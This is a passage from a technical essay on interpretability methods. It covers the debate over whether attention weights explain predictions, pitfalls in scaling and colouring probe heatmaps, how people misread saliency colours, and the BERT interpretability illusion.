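Here θ is a vector of learned weights and σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers coloured each word by α_t to make the map.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different answers. They tested both predictions on film reviews, news topics, hospital records, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

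To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the answer changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the IMDB film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradient, and about 0.3 between attention and deletion. On posts about hockey or baseball, τ between attention and gradient was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. In a simpler model, whose encoder handled each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both datasets.

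For the second, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors h_t and changed only the attention weights. In one review, the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Over whole datasets, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The difference was often close to the maximum possible.

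This can happen when the encoder spreads the negative verdict over several words. The model averages the vectors and then multiplies by θ, which is the same as giving each word a score θ · h_t and averaging the scores. Suppose "what", "a" and "waste" score −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any attention weights then give an average between −4.5 and −4.7, and a probability of about 0.01. If the encoder had not mixed information between words, the scores might be 0, 0 and −4.7. Putting all the weight on "waste" would still give about 0.01, but putting it all on "a" would give 0.5.

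One exception was predicting diabetes from hospital records, where moving the attention did change the model's answer, probably because a few words were decisive. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, and that the model's own attention layer might never produce the weights they found.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer's output. They left aside how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision flipped. Their main model assigned attention to whole sentences, and each text typically had ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight flipped the decision much more often than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts,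 depending on the dataset, neither removal flipped it.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the decision flipped, and did the same in order of gradient. For every model with an encoder that mixed in context, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

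### What would count as an explanation

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but not the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for every text, so they could adjust 179 numbers for a 179-word review. A model's attention layer can't set the weights for each text independently, because it uses the same parameters for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

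One test they proposed replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights for every word. This barely mattered on news topics, where the F1 score (an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped both news datasets from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Another test trains the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between runs, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found there were less remarkable than they seemed.

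They also gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this network too. The alternative weights came from an "adversary", a complete model that they trained to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. The scores below are F1.

| Weights used by the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
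|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On full film reviews, the adversary classified as well as the original model, but its attention weights made the simpler network perform worse. The original weights therefore carried information about the words that was missing from the adversary's weights. The anaemia dataset was an exception, and there the adversary's attention had stayed closer to the original.

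The adversarial models are still evidence against treating an attention map as the one true explanation of a prediction. With milder settings, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that predicted as well as the originals on all four datasets but attended to clearly different words. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that anyone looking for the one true explanation should hesitate.

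Later work questioned an assumption both sides had shared. Chaszczewicz, Neely and colleagues (2021) found little correlation among a range of methods for scoring a word's importance. Low agreement between attention and gradients is therefore weak evidence against attention in particular, unless we have reason to think that gradients are right.

### Attention maps in current research

Researchers have often described individual attention heads in language models by the grammatical relations their maps seem to show. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for the relation between a word and its category, such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". When they shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, the maps still looked linguistically structured.

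This resembles the bird that remained visible in a random network, but the evidence is weaker. Abdelhalim and colleagues didn't measure how structured the maps looked or count how many looked structured, so their result depends on the kind of visual judgement it warns against. Their explanation is better supported. By the middle layers, the vector at a token's position had become much less similar to the token's starting vector, because attention keeps mixing in information from other positions. A line drawn between two words in such a layer therefore connects two vectors that each contain information from other words too.

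The same paper also tests a method closer to probing. The method uses BERT's starting vector for a word to predict features that people list for that word, such as what the thing looks like. On one collection of features, shuffling the features lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.10. The shuffled scores were less than half the real ones on all three collections, so Abdelhalim and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the results nearly the same. But the shuffled score was also well above the 0.01 they got with random numbers, so part of the real score must come from the shape of the data. Replacing correct categories with random ones lowered the score only to 0.23. This small drop may not count against the method, because they left all the other features intact, and those may account for most of the score.

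Researchers now treat attention maps mainly as a source of hypotheses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends confirming them by removing the head and observing the effect. At Anthropic, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis*, a tool that shows one head's attention over many texts and breaks down why the head attends from one token to another. The internal version also accepts new sentences.

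One head often attended between places and people, but the maps alone didn't reveal a rule, so Luger and colleagues wrote 185 new sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country, with one city that didn't belong. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. Another head attended from the second piece of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. From the examples, this seemed to hold for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, strong attention stopped after 1986.

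In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head that picks out foreign cities attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a", which a reader couldn't have guessed from the word itself. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

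### What carries over to probe heatmaps

A saliency map starts from the model's output, and an attention map shows numbers that the model uses. A probe heatmap instead depends on labels that a researcher chose, and the model never uses the probe's weights. Some of the tests therefore measure something different when we apply them to a probe.

Shuffling labels takes much less compute with a probe, because we can shuffle the labels of its training texts, refit it and redraw the heatmap without retraining the model. This tests whether the heatmap's pattern depends on the concept, while the 2018 version tested whether the pattern depended on what the model had learned.

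The shuffled plot will rarely look like random speckle, because the residual stream has something like edges of its own. Take a probe that uses the difference of class means. Each layer adds its update to the vectors, so the class means also change by the average update, and

w_l = w_(l−1) + (mean update for one class − mean update for the other)

The activation h(l, t) equals h(l−1, t) plus an update. Where the updates are small compared with the running sum, a token that scores high in one layer will usually score high in the next, even if the classes are meaningless. Shuffled labels can therefore produce a tall bright column that looks like a concept persisting through the network.

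The weight-randomisation test for saliency maps has to be redesigned for probes. A gradient runs back from the output through every layer, so randomising the top layer can change the whole saliency map. A probe at layer 5 uses an activation that depends only on layers 1 to 5. If we randomise from the top down, the heatmap rows below the random layers stay exactly the same, so the result doesn't test the method. We would have to start at the bottom or randomise every layer at once. We would also have to refit the probe, because its old weights would pick out an arbitrary direction in the new activations. Without refitting, almost any heatmap would change drastically and appear to pass, which is the problem with noise that Binder and colleagues found. With refitting, the test measures whether the concept can be decoded from an untrained model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites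 cases where probes did recover information from randomised embeddings.

The same method of comparing two plots works for probe heatmaps. It makes sense to keep the signs when measuring similarity, since a heatmap with red and blue swapped has the opposite meaning but bright cells in the same places. Because heatmaps are noisy, a difference between the real heatmap and the shuffled one is informative only if two real heatmaps, from probes fitted to separate halves of the training texts, resemble each other. Comparing these two also shows how much variation to expect when nothing important has changed, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight training runs did.

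Yona and Greenfeld's two-object pictures adapt well to text. Someone could write texts in which lying and violence vary independently, and fit one probe to each label using the same activations. In a new text with a lie in one sentence and a threat in another, the two heatmaps should be bright in different places. If both are bright over the threat, at least one heatmap is mislabeled. An honesty heatmap can't reveal this error when the lie is the only striking phrase in the text, for the same reason that a lone digit couldn't reveal much about guided backpropagation.

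The experiments on attention weights don't carry over directly to probes. Jain and Wallace could change the attention weights and see whether the model's answer changed, but changing a probe's weights does nothing to the model, so a comparable experiment has to change the activations. Their worry about alternatives does apply, because many different probes can fit the same training texts perfectly and still colour a new text differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies, so a serious rival has to be a single probe that classifies new texts as well as the original does. Recolouring one sentence at a time to show that another picture is possible proves little.

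The example of "Ivory" and "a" applies directly to probe heatmaps. A heatmap prints a word under each column, but the activation above the word may hold information from anywhere earlier in the text. A bright cell over "a" or "gun" may therefore have nothing to do with that word. One can check this by changing an earlier part of the text but not the word itself, then scoring the word again.

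## Choosing the scale, the colours and the tokens to leave out

Two heatmaps are comparable only if they use the same scale, and several scales are reasonable. With the same activations and probes, the brightest cell can be in the first layer under one scale and in the last layer under another.

### One set of activations, three heatmaps

The simplest option is to colour the raw score, s = w · h + b. Another is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

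c(l, t) = w_l · h(l, t) / (‖w_l‖ × ‖h(l, t)‖)

The length of a vector, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors. One can also compute a z-score for each layer:

z(l, t) = (s(l, t) − mean_l) / sd_l

Here mean_l and sd_l are the average and standard deviation of the same probe's scores at layer l on neutral text, such as a few hundred ordinary replies. A z-score of 2 means the cell's score is two standard deviations above the neutral-text average at that layer.

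This example reuses "I never saw it" with new invented activations, which have length 10 at layer 1, 50 at layer 2 and 200 at layer 3. Every probe has a vector of length 1 and no offset, so the raw score is the cosine times the activation's length. On neutral text, the raw scores average 0, 5 and 20 at the three layers, with standard deviations of 0.5, 5 and 4. On each scale, red marks cells with at least two thirds of the highest value, orange marks other cells with at least one third, and white marks the rest.

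| Scale | Layer | I | never | saw | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3 | 🟥 20 | 🟥 22 | 🟥 24 | 🟥 20 |
| | 2 | ⬜ 5 | 🟧 15 | 🟧 10 | ⬜ 5 |
| | 1 | ⬜ 0 | ⬜ 1 | ⬜ 2 | ⬜ 0 |
| Cosine | 3 | 🟧 0.10 | 🟧 0.11 | 🟧 0.12 | 🟧 0.10 |
| | 2 | 🟧 0.10 | 🟥 0.30 | 🟥 0.20 | 🟧 0.10 |
| | 1 | ⬜ 0.00 | 🟧 0.10 | 🟥 0.20 | ⬜ 0.00 |
| z-score | 3 | ⬜ 0 | ⬜ 0.5 | ⬜ 1 | ⬜ 0 |
| | 2 | ⬜ 0 | 🟧 2 | ⬜ 1 | ⬜ 0 |
| | 1 | ⬜ 0 | 🟧 2 | 🟥 4 | ⬜ 0 |

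The heatmap looks different on each of the three scales, although the arithmetic is correct in all of them. On the raw scale, the last layer is red at every token, even "I", which might suggest that dishonesty builds up through the network. On the cosine scale, the peak is at "never" in the middle layer. On the z-score scale, the peak is at "saw" in the first layer, which would suggest that the model detects the lie almost at once.

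The z-score can't change the order of tokens within a layer, because it subtracts one constant from the whole row and divides by another. It only affects comparisons between layers, and it stays the same if someone multiplies a layer's w and b by ten. Cosine similarity can reorder a row. A token with a raw score of 6 and a vector of length 60 has a cosine of 0.1, while one with a raw score of 4 and a vector of length 20 has a cosine of 0.2.

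For comparing layers, the z-score is probably the best default, but it only measures how unusual a score is for its layer. The z-score of 4 in the example comes from a raw score of just 2 and a very small spread in the neutral scores. If neutral scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them have z-scores above 2, so a grid of 32 layers by 40 tokens would contain about 29 such cells for an ordinary reply. If the neutral text is encyclopaedia articles, every chat reply may look unusual simply because it is chat.

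### Why late layers look bright

Activations usually get longer as the model adds updates to them. If a layer adds an update u to an activation h, then

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h · u) + ‖u‖²

so the vector grows unless the update cancels enough of what is already there. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through a simple case in which every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. After L layers the length is about √L. A later layer then needs a longer update to have much effect on the sum, which speeds up the growth. If each update is 30% as long as the vector it joins, and at right angles to it, the length grows by about 4% per layer and quadruples over 32 layers.

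Real growth can be much steeper. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean length in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model, rises from 9.26 to 941.86 across the network. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes exponential growth in several models.

Suppose the cosine between activation and probe is 0.1 in every layer, and every probe vector has length 1. An activation of length 10 scores 1 and one of length 200 scores 20, although the cosine is the same. A difference-of-means probe makes this worse unless its vector w is rescaled to length 1, because the length of w is the distance between the class means, which tends to grow with the activations. If both grow twentyfold, the score grows four hundredfold.

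This could explain part of a pattern that Huan and colleagues describe in their scans of a lying and an honest answer. They report minimal lying signals in layers 0 to 10, highly variable signals in layers 10 to 15 and steady signals from layer 15 to 31, and conclude that the last group of layers improves the quality of the lie. Longer activations in later layers could produce faint early rows and strong late ones even if the layers didn't have different roles in lying. The difference between the two answers within a layer is safer evidence, since it doesn't depend on comparing layers. Separate evidence also supports the role of the middle layers, since switching off components in layers up to about 15 made the model worse at lying. Redrawing the scans with z-scores would show whether the late layers still stand out.

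One argument for cosine similarity is that later computation in these models responds to the direction of an activation and hardly at all to its length. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes how each layer in Pythia and Qwen, two families of open models, normalises its own copy of the activation before using it, while the running sum stays unnormalised. The most common form of normalisation divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant.

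Cosine similarity can make a concept seem to fade across layers when it has only stopped growing. Suppose the probe's direction is the same in every layer, an early layer adds a component of size 2 along it, and no later layer changes that component. The raw score stays at 2, but the cosine falls from 0.2 to 0.01 as the length of the activation vector grows from 10 to 200. The information is still there, though it makes up a smaller share of the next layer's input.

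A cosine of zero isn't necessarily neutral either. The *Primer* notes that the activations of randomly chosen tokens tend to point in similar directions, which researchers call anisotropy. Ordinary text in the toy example has an average cosine of 0.1 at layer 3, so the orange cells there mean very little. One can subtract this neutral average from the cosines or convert them to z-scores. Sofroniew and colleagues, who used cosine similarity to compare emotional prompts, also removed from their probes directions that are common in neutral text.

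### The first token and punctuation

A few tokens have activation vectors far longer than those of their neighbours. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports individual entries of about 2,000, called massive activations, in LLaMA2-7B vectors whose median entry is about 0.2. In this model they always occupy the same two places in the vector, and they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and last until about layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of". The same tokens are often attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention weight from later tokens regardless of their meaning.

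Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* why the first token is special. It can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way whatever follows. This steers it towards a direction that an early layer amplifies enormously, producing the spike. When they put each vocabulary item first, more than 98% produced the spike in all seven models. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they are transformed similarly. The details may still change, as *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single entry of the vector that enters the amplifying layer and reports that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

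How much these tokens distort a heatmap depends on the probe's weights in the two dimensions where their activations are very large. In LLaMA2-7B, those activations average 2,557 and −1,507. A unit-length probe vector with 4,096 entries has typical weights of about 0.016, but even weights of 0.01 and −0.01 would add about 41 to the score. If every other token scores between −3 and 3, a colour scale from −41 to 41 squeezes them into 7% of its range, and most of the plot looks white. On a cosine scale, the same two dimensions give the first token a score of only about 0.014, so its column looks white instead.

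Neither colour reveals much about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set each activation to its average over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these values, but they are nearly the same for every input.

They can also distort the z-scores and the probe. If 990 of 1,000 neutral tokens have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other ten are first tokens that score 100, the overall mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10. A cell with a score of 3 then gets a z-score of 0.2 instead of 3. The larger spike in LLaMA2-7B also varies between texts, with a standard deviation of 141. A difference-of-means probe fitted to spike tokens from 100 unrelated texts per class would typically give the spike's entry a weight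 of around 20 by chance alone, while ordinary entries would get weights of a fraction of 1.

Leaving these cells out is therefore reasonable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that once the spike has appeared, the activations of different spike tokens have cosine similarities close to 1, so normalisation removes most of what distinguished them. If the software puts the same start marker before every text, the marker's activation is identical every time.

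The rule for excluding cells should not depend on the probe score, so it is not legitimate to drop a full stop because it scored high in an honest reply. One could instead exclude any cell whose activation norm is more than ten times the median at that layer, and apply this rule to the training texts, the neutral text and every text in the comparison. Greying out the excluded cells is better than deleting them, since readers can then see what is missing.

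A rule about length is also safer than a fixed list of tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B the spike sits on the start marker if the text has one, and on the first full stop if it doesn't. Some models may have almost no spikes to exclude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation step after each block. This reduced the largest entry from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of attention sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. So a token can attract a lot of attention without stretching the colour scale.

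Leaving out all punctuation and formatting can remove the most interesting columns. Sofroniew and colleagues take some of their readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. Huan and colleagues used a lens, a readout that translates an activation into the vocabulary words it favours, and found candidate lies at the formatting tokens before the reply. Bajwa and Poesio excluded formatting tokens when they trained a probe for high-stakes situations, because these tokens made up 53% of a training example, were identical in both classes and diluted the average. That is a good reason to exclude them when averaging over tokens, but not when plotting each token separately.

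### Midpoints, limits and smoothing

Papers differ on what the colours mean. Red stands for deception in Bajwa and Poesio's plot, and Huan and colleagues use red and yellow for lying and green for truth. In *Why Representation Engineering Works* (2025), blue marks the presence of a concept and red its opposite. Red therefore means dishonesty in its honesty scans, which matches the other two papers fairly well, but it means less power in its power scans.

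White in the middle of a colour scale suggests a neutral score, so the midpoint needs a justification. Bajwa and Poesio point out that logistic-regression scores centre on zero while raw difference-of-means scores don't, and that no threshold carries over between the two methods or from training-style texts to new ones. Without its offset of −6, the toy probe fitted earlier to two pairs of examples would score the honest ones +4 and +3, and the heatmap would colour them red. The average score on neutral text is usually a better midpoint than the halfway point between the training classes, because white then marks a score that is typical of ordinary text.

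Clipping gives all scores beyond some limit the same colour. This keeps a few extreme cells from washing out the rest, but with limits at ±3, a z-score of 4 looks the same as one of 40. The colour bar should therefore show the limits, and the limits should come from neutral text rather than the text on display.

Scaling each text separately is riskier. Suppose the scores in an honest reply run from −0.2 to 0.3 and those in a lie from −1 to 5. If each plot uses the full set of colours for its own range, both will contain a cell in the deepest red. Plotting software often does this by default, so a pair of heatmaps needs one colour bar that covers both ranges.

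Smoothing averages neighbouring cells to make a noisy plot easier to read. If one token scores 6 and the tokens around it score 0, a centred average over three tokens gives 2, 2 and 2, and the concept seems to appear one token early. Averaging each token with the two before it avoids this, but the concept then seems to last two tokens too long. Smoothing across layers blurs which layer the concept first appears in. Smoothing may help with a general overview, but a claim about timing needs the unsmoothed scores.

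### Hiding weak scores

Researchers often colour only the cells above a threshold. In their example passages, Sofroniew and colleagues highlight tokens above the 90th percentile of a large dataset. This makes the strongest responses easy to find, but a token just under the threshold looks the same as the lowest-scoring token in the dataset.

Brain imaging maps have commonly hidden values below a threshold for decades. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing those values faintly instead, with full colour and an outline for values above the threshold. In one example, a conventional map shows a single active region on the right side of the brain. Four different sets of results could produce that map: similar activity on both sides, opposite activity on the two sides, activity on the right only, and what looks like noise. The four are easy to tell apart when the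 weak values are visible.

Taylor and colleagues also compared maps from nine teams that had analysed the same brain scans. With a hard threshold the teams seemed to disagree, but the full maps mostly showed similar patterns at different strengths. The threshold had made differences in strength look like differences in location. Some of the contrast in the study's numbers arose because the researchers compared the thresholded maps by overlap and the full maps by correlation, which ignores differences in overall strength. Thresholded maps were also unstable. When the researchers left out participants one at a time from a group of 47, one removal reduced the number of regions above the threshold by 25% and another increased it by 18%, while the full maps changed little.

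A heatmap can use the same method to fade cells below the threshold instead of hiding them. With a threshold of z = 3, weaker cells could have an opacity of (|z|/3)², which is 93% at z = 2.9 and 25% at z = 1.5. If "never" scores 2.9 and "saw" scores 3.1, a hard threshold would make the lie seem to begin at "saw", but with fading the two tokens look almost equally strong.

Some neuroscientists object that showing weak values will encourage false positives or complicate the story. Taylor and colleagues reply that the outlines still mark the same regions as before, and that readers should know if there is a lot of activity just below the threshold. Their case rests on worked examples, and readers might still find meaning in noise when they see faint colours. Two of their other suggestions would help. They show the size of an effect as well as its statistical strength, and in a new scan of a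 dead salmon they include the area outside the fish. The equivalents for a probe heatmap are giving raw scores along with z-scores and including some tokens where the concept should be absent.

### How people read coloured words

Even with a well-chosen scale, readers may misjudge the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word shaded in red. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The shades were random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the shade from the effects of the word itself.

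The shade had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people were mostly reading the plot as intended. But for a given shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words cover more coloured area. Words in short sentences got higher ratings, as did strongly positive or negative words. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Ratings drifted upwards over the session. Some people treated very light shades as no colour, so readers may take weak scores for zero if the plot fades them.

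Two further studies tested how far these results generalise. In one, 25 German speakers rated words from a supposed fact-checking model. In the other, 60 people rated English reviews coloured by integrated gradients, a saliency method. Word length had an effect in both studies, but sentence length and drift over the session had an effect only in the German one. The effect of positive or negative words did not recur in the second set of English reviews.

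If these results carry over to probe scores, readers of a coloured strip of text would pay too little attention to short words like "not". A grid with equally wide columns should avoid this. The influence of emotive words is more worrying, although the evidence for it is weaker. A probe that has learned vocabulary rather than intent tends to give high scores to words like "gun" and "lie", and a reader who expects those words to matter would be slow to suspect that anything is wrong with the probe.

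Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the study with 60 people. One replaced the colours with a small bar for each word, which removed the effect of word length. The other used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would misjudge and adjusted their shades. This removed the drift over the session but introduced a different word-length bias that was just as strong. Most other distortions remained under both methods, including the tendency to judge a word against the rest of its sentence.

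In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues tested whether the colour of one word changes how important the next word looks. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences, shaded at random for 64 raters and by an attribution method for another 36. With random shades, a word to the left in the same phrase, like "New" before "York", raised the importance rating of a moderately shaded word if it was darker and lowered it if it was lighter. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important next to a darker one.

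The evidence that neighbouring tokens affect ratings is weaker than the evidence for word length, which the follow-up confirmed. The p-values for the three neighbour effects with random shades were 0.002, 0.038 and 0.049, and a neighbour to the right in the same phrase had no detectable effect. With the real attribution method, the right-hand neighbour in a phrase pulled some ratings towards its own shade and pushed others away. Jacovi and colleagues present the result as proof that such effects exist, not as a rule for correcting them. Both papers tested crowdworkers, who may read colours differently from researchers. When a claim depends on one token being brighter than the next, it is safer to print both scores.

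## Choosing the texts and reading the plot blind

A heatmap with a sensible scale can still mislead if its author chose the text because the colours looked convincing. Readers who see only that heatmap can't tell how many others were plotted. Suppose a probe has learned nothing, but on 5% of texts its colours happen to look meaningful, for instance by turning red just as a speaker starts to lie. If the texts are independent, someone who plots 10 of them has a 40% chance of finding at least one such heatmap, and someone who plots 50 has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

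Trying several probes, layers or colour scales on each text also adds chances of finding a convincing plot by luck, though fewer than the same number of new texts would, because plots of the same text resemble each other. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that inspecting pictures can lead researchers to cherry-pick without meaning to, and compare the practice to a Rorschach test that reinforces what they already believe.

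Published examples may be unrepresentative for the same reason. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats some of Anthropic's work on features, which are directions that an algorithm finds in a model's activations without using labels. The main findings held up on a different model, but the behavior of many features didn't match their automatically written descriptions. The paper concludes that the features in well-known demonstrations may not be typical.

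### Fixing the sample first

The simplest protection is to choose the texts before drawing any heatmaps. One could put 200 held-out replies in random order, write down the rule that produced the list, plot all of them and print the first six. A striking text from outside the list can still serve as an illustration if it has a caption such as "the clearest of 50".

Choosing six panels at random avoids cherry-picking, but six panels are not very informative. If the pattern is missing from 10% of texts, all six panels will still show it 53% of the time, and all of 20 panels would show it 12% of the time. It is therefore better to define the pattern in advance, for example as "the highest-scoring token falls inside the false sentence", and count how often it occurs in the whole sample.

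A paper should show some of the probe's failures beside its successes, because the failures often suggest what the probe is responding to. For a lie probe with a threshold, lies and honest texts can each score high or low, which makes four groups. An author can print two random texts from each group, with the group's size above them. Readers need the sizes because the probe will be wrong on half of the eight printed texts even if it is wrong on only 5% of all texts.

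Texts with middling scores are easy to leave out. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes features by giving a language model the 10 tokens with the highest activation and 15 with none. If a feature responded strongly to coffee and moderately to every other drink, these examples might suggest that it responded only to coffee. *DECODE* (2026) instead divides the texts that activate a feature into four bands by strength and samples five from each. The same sampling works for heatmaps if one sorts the texts by average probe score.

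### The BERT illusion

The term "interpretability illusion" comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wanted to know whether single neurons in BERT have meanings that people can recognise. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model and kept one vector of 768 numbers per sentence, the last layer's activation at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. They treated each of the 768 entries as a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they sorted the sentences by its value and looked for something the top ten had in common.

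The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection, but no two of these meanings were compatible. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters were taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

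To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people examine each set of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction, and some were drawn at random. To score a sentence for a random direction, the researchers took the dot product of its vector with random weights, which is the same calculation as a probe score but with an untrained probe. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-scoring or random. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

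| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns were as common for random directions as for neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between them. But the gap between either rate and the rate for random sentences is much too large to be chance. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, whereas a neuron with one consistent meaning would have had one.

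The last row of the table shows the risk of working alone. Counted separately, each annotator had about a one in three chance of finding a pattern in ten random sentences. Requiring two annotators to agree cut this to 14%.

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each collection covers a narrow range of language. A linear classifier could accurately predict which collection a sentence came from using its vector, so a neuron's top-ranked sentences lie in a different region of the space for each collection.

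Another explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of any direction is likely to contain a cluster of related sentences, even if the direction has no meaning. The researchers tested this by checking whether the top ten sentences resembled each other about as much as they resembled their nearest neighbours in the whole collection. The overlap was 0.026 for sets in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. A few outlying sentences also recur: one Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But outliers can't be the whole explanation, because the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

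The remaining cause is the annotators. One of them found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25.

Some directions in BERT do have a meaning that holds across collections, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent along each neuron's scale. For 1.9% of word-neuron pairs, this happened in all four collections, which would be extremely rare by chance.

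### From ranked sentences to token grids

The BERT experiment differs from a probe heatmap in that it used one vector per sentence and focused almost entirely on the last layer. The researchers left individual tokens to future work, but they looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too. More importantly, nobody had trained the neurons or the random directions to detect anything, while a probe is trained on labelled texts and its accuracy is measured on held-out ones. If a probe separates new lies from new honest statements, that is evidence in its favour, and there was no such evidence for neuron 221.

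In a heatmap too, a pattern among the brightest cells adds little to that evidence. A reader who looks for what the red tokens have in common is doing what the annotators did, but with a ranking within one text instead of across a whole collection. The clustering may well be stronger in a heatmap, because shuffled labels can produce tall bright columns and neighbouring tokens share a context. Even a probe with random weights could therefore colour a whole phrase red in several layers.

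If a team fits its probe to chat replies and chooses every heatmap from chat replies, it might find a pattern that holds only there. One check is to rank tokens by probe score in several collections, such as chats, news reports and novels, and show the top ten from each, in context and among sets of random tokens, to people who don't know the probe's name. If they describe the top tokens of a "dishonesty" probe as denials in the chats, court cases in the news and family quarrels in the novels, the name is at best a loose description of what the probe detects.

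### Hiding the real plot in a lineup

Statisticians have had the same trouble with scatterplots and histograms, and developed two procedures that don't require deciding in advance what to look for. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) treats the person looking at the plot as the statistical test. As with any test, its false positive rate must then be measured, which here is how often the person sees a pattern when there is none.

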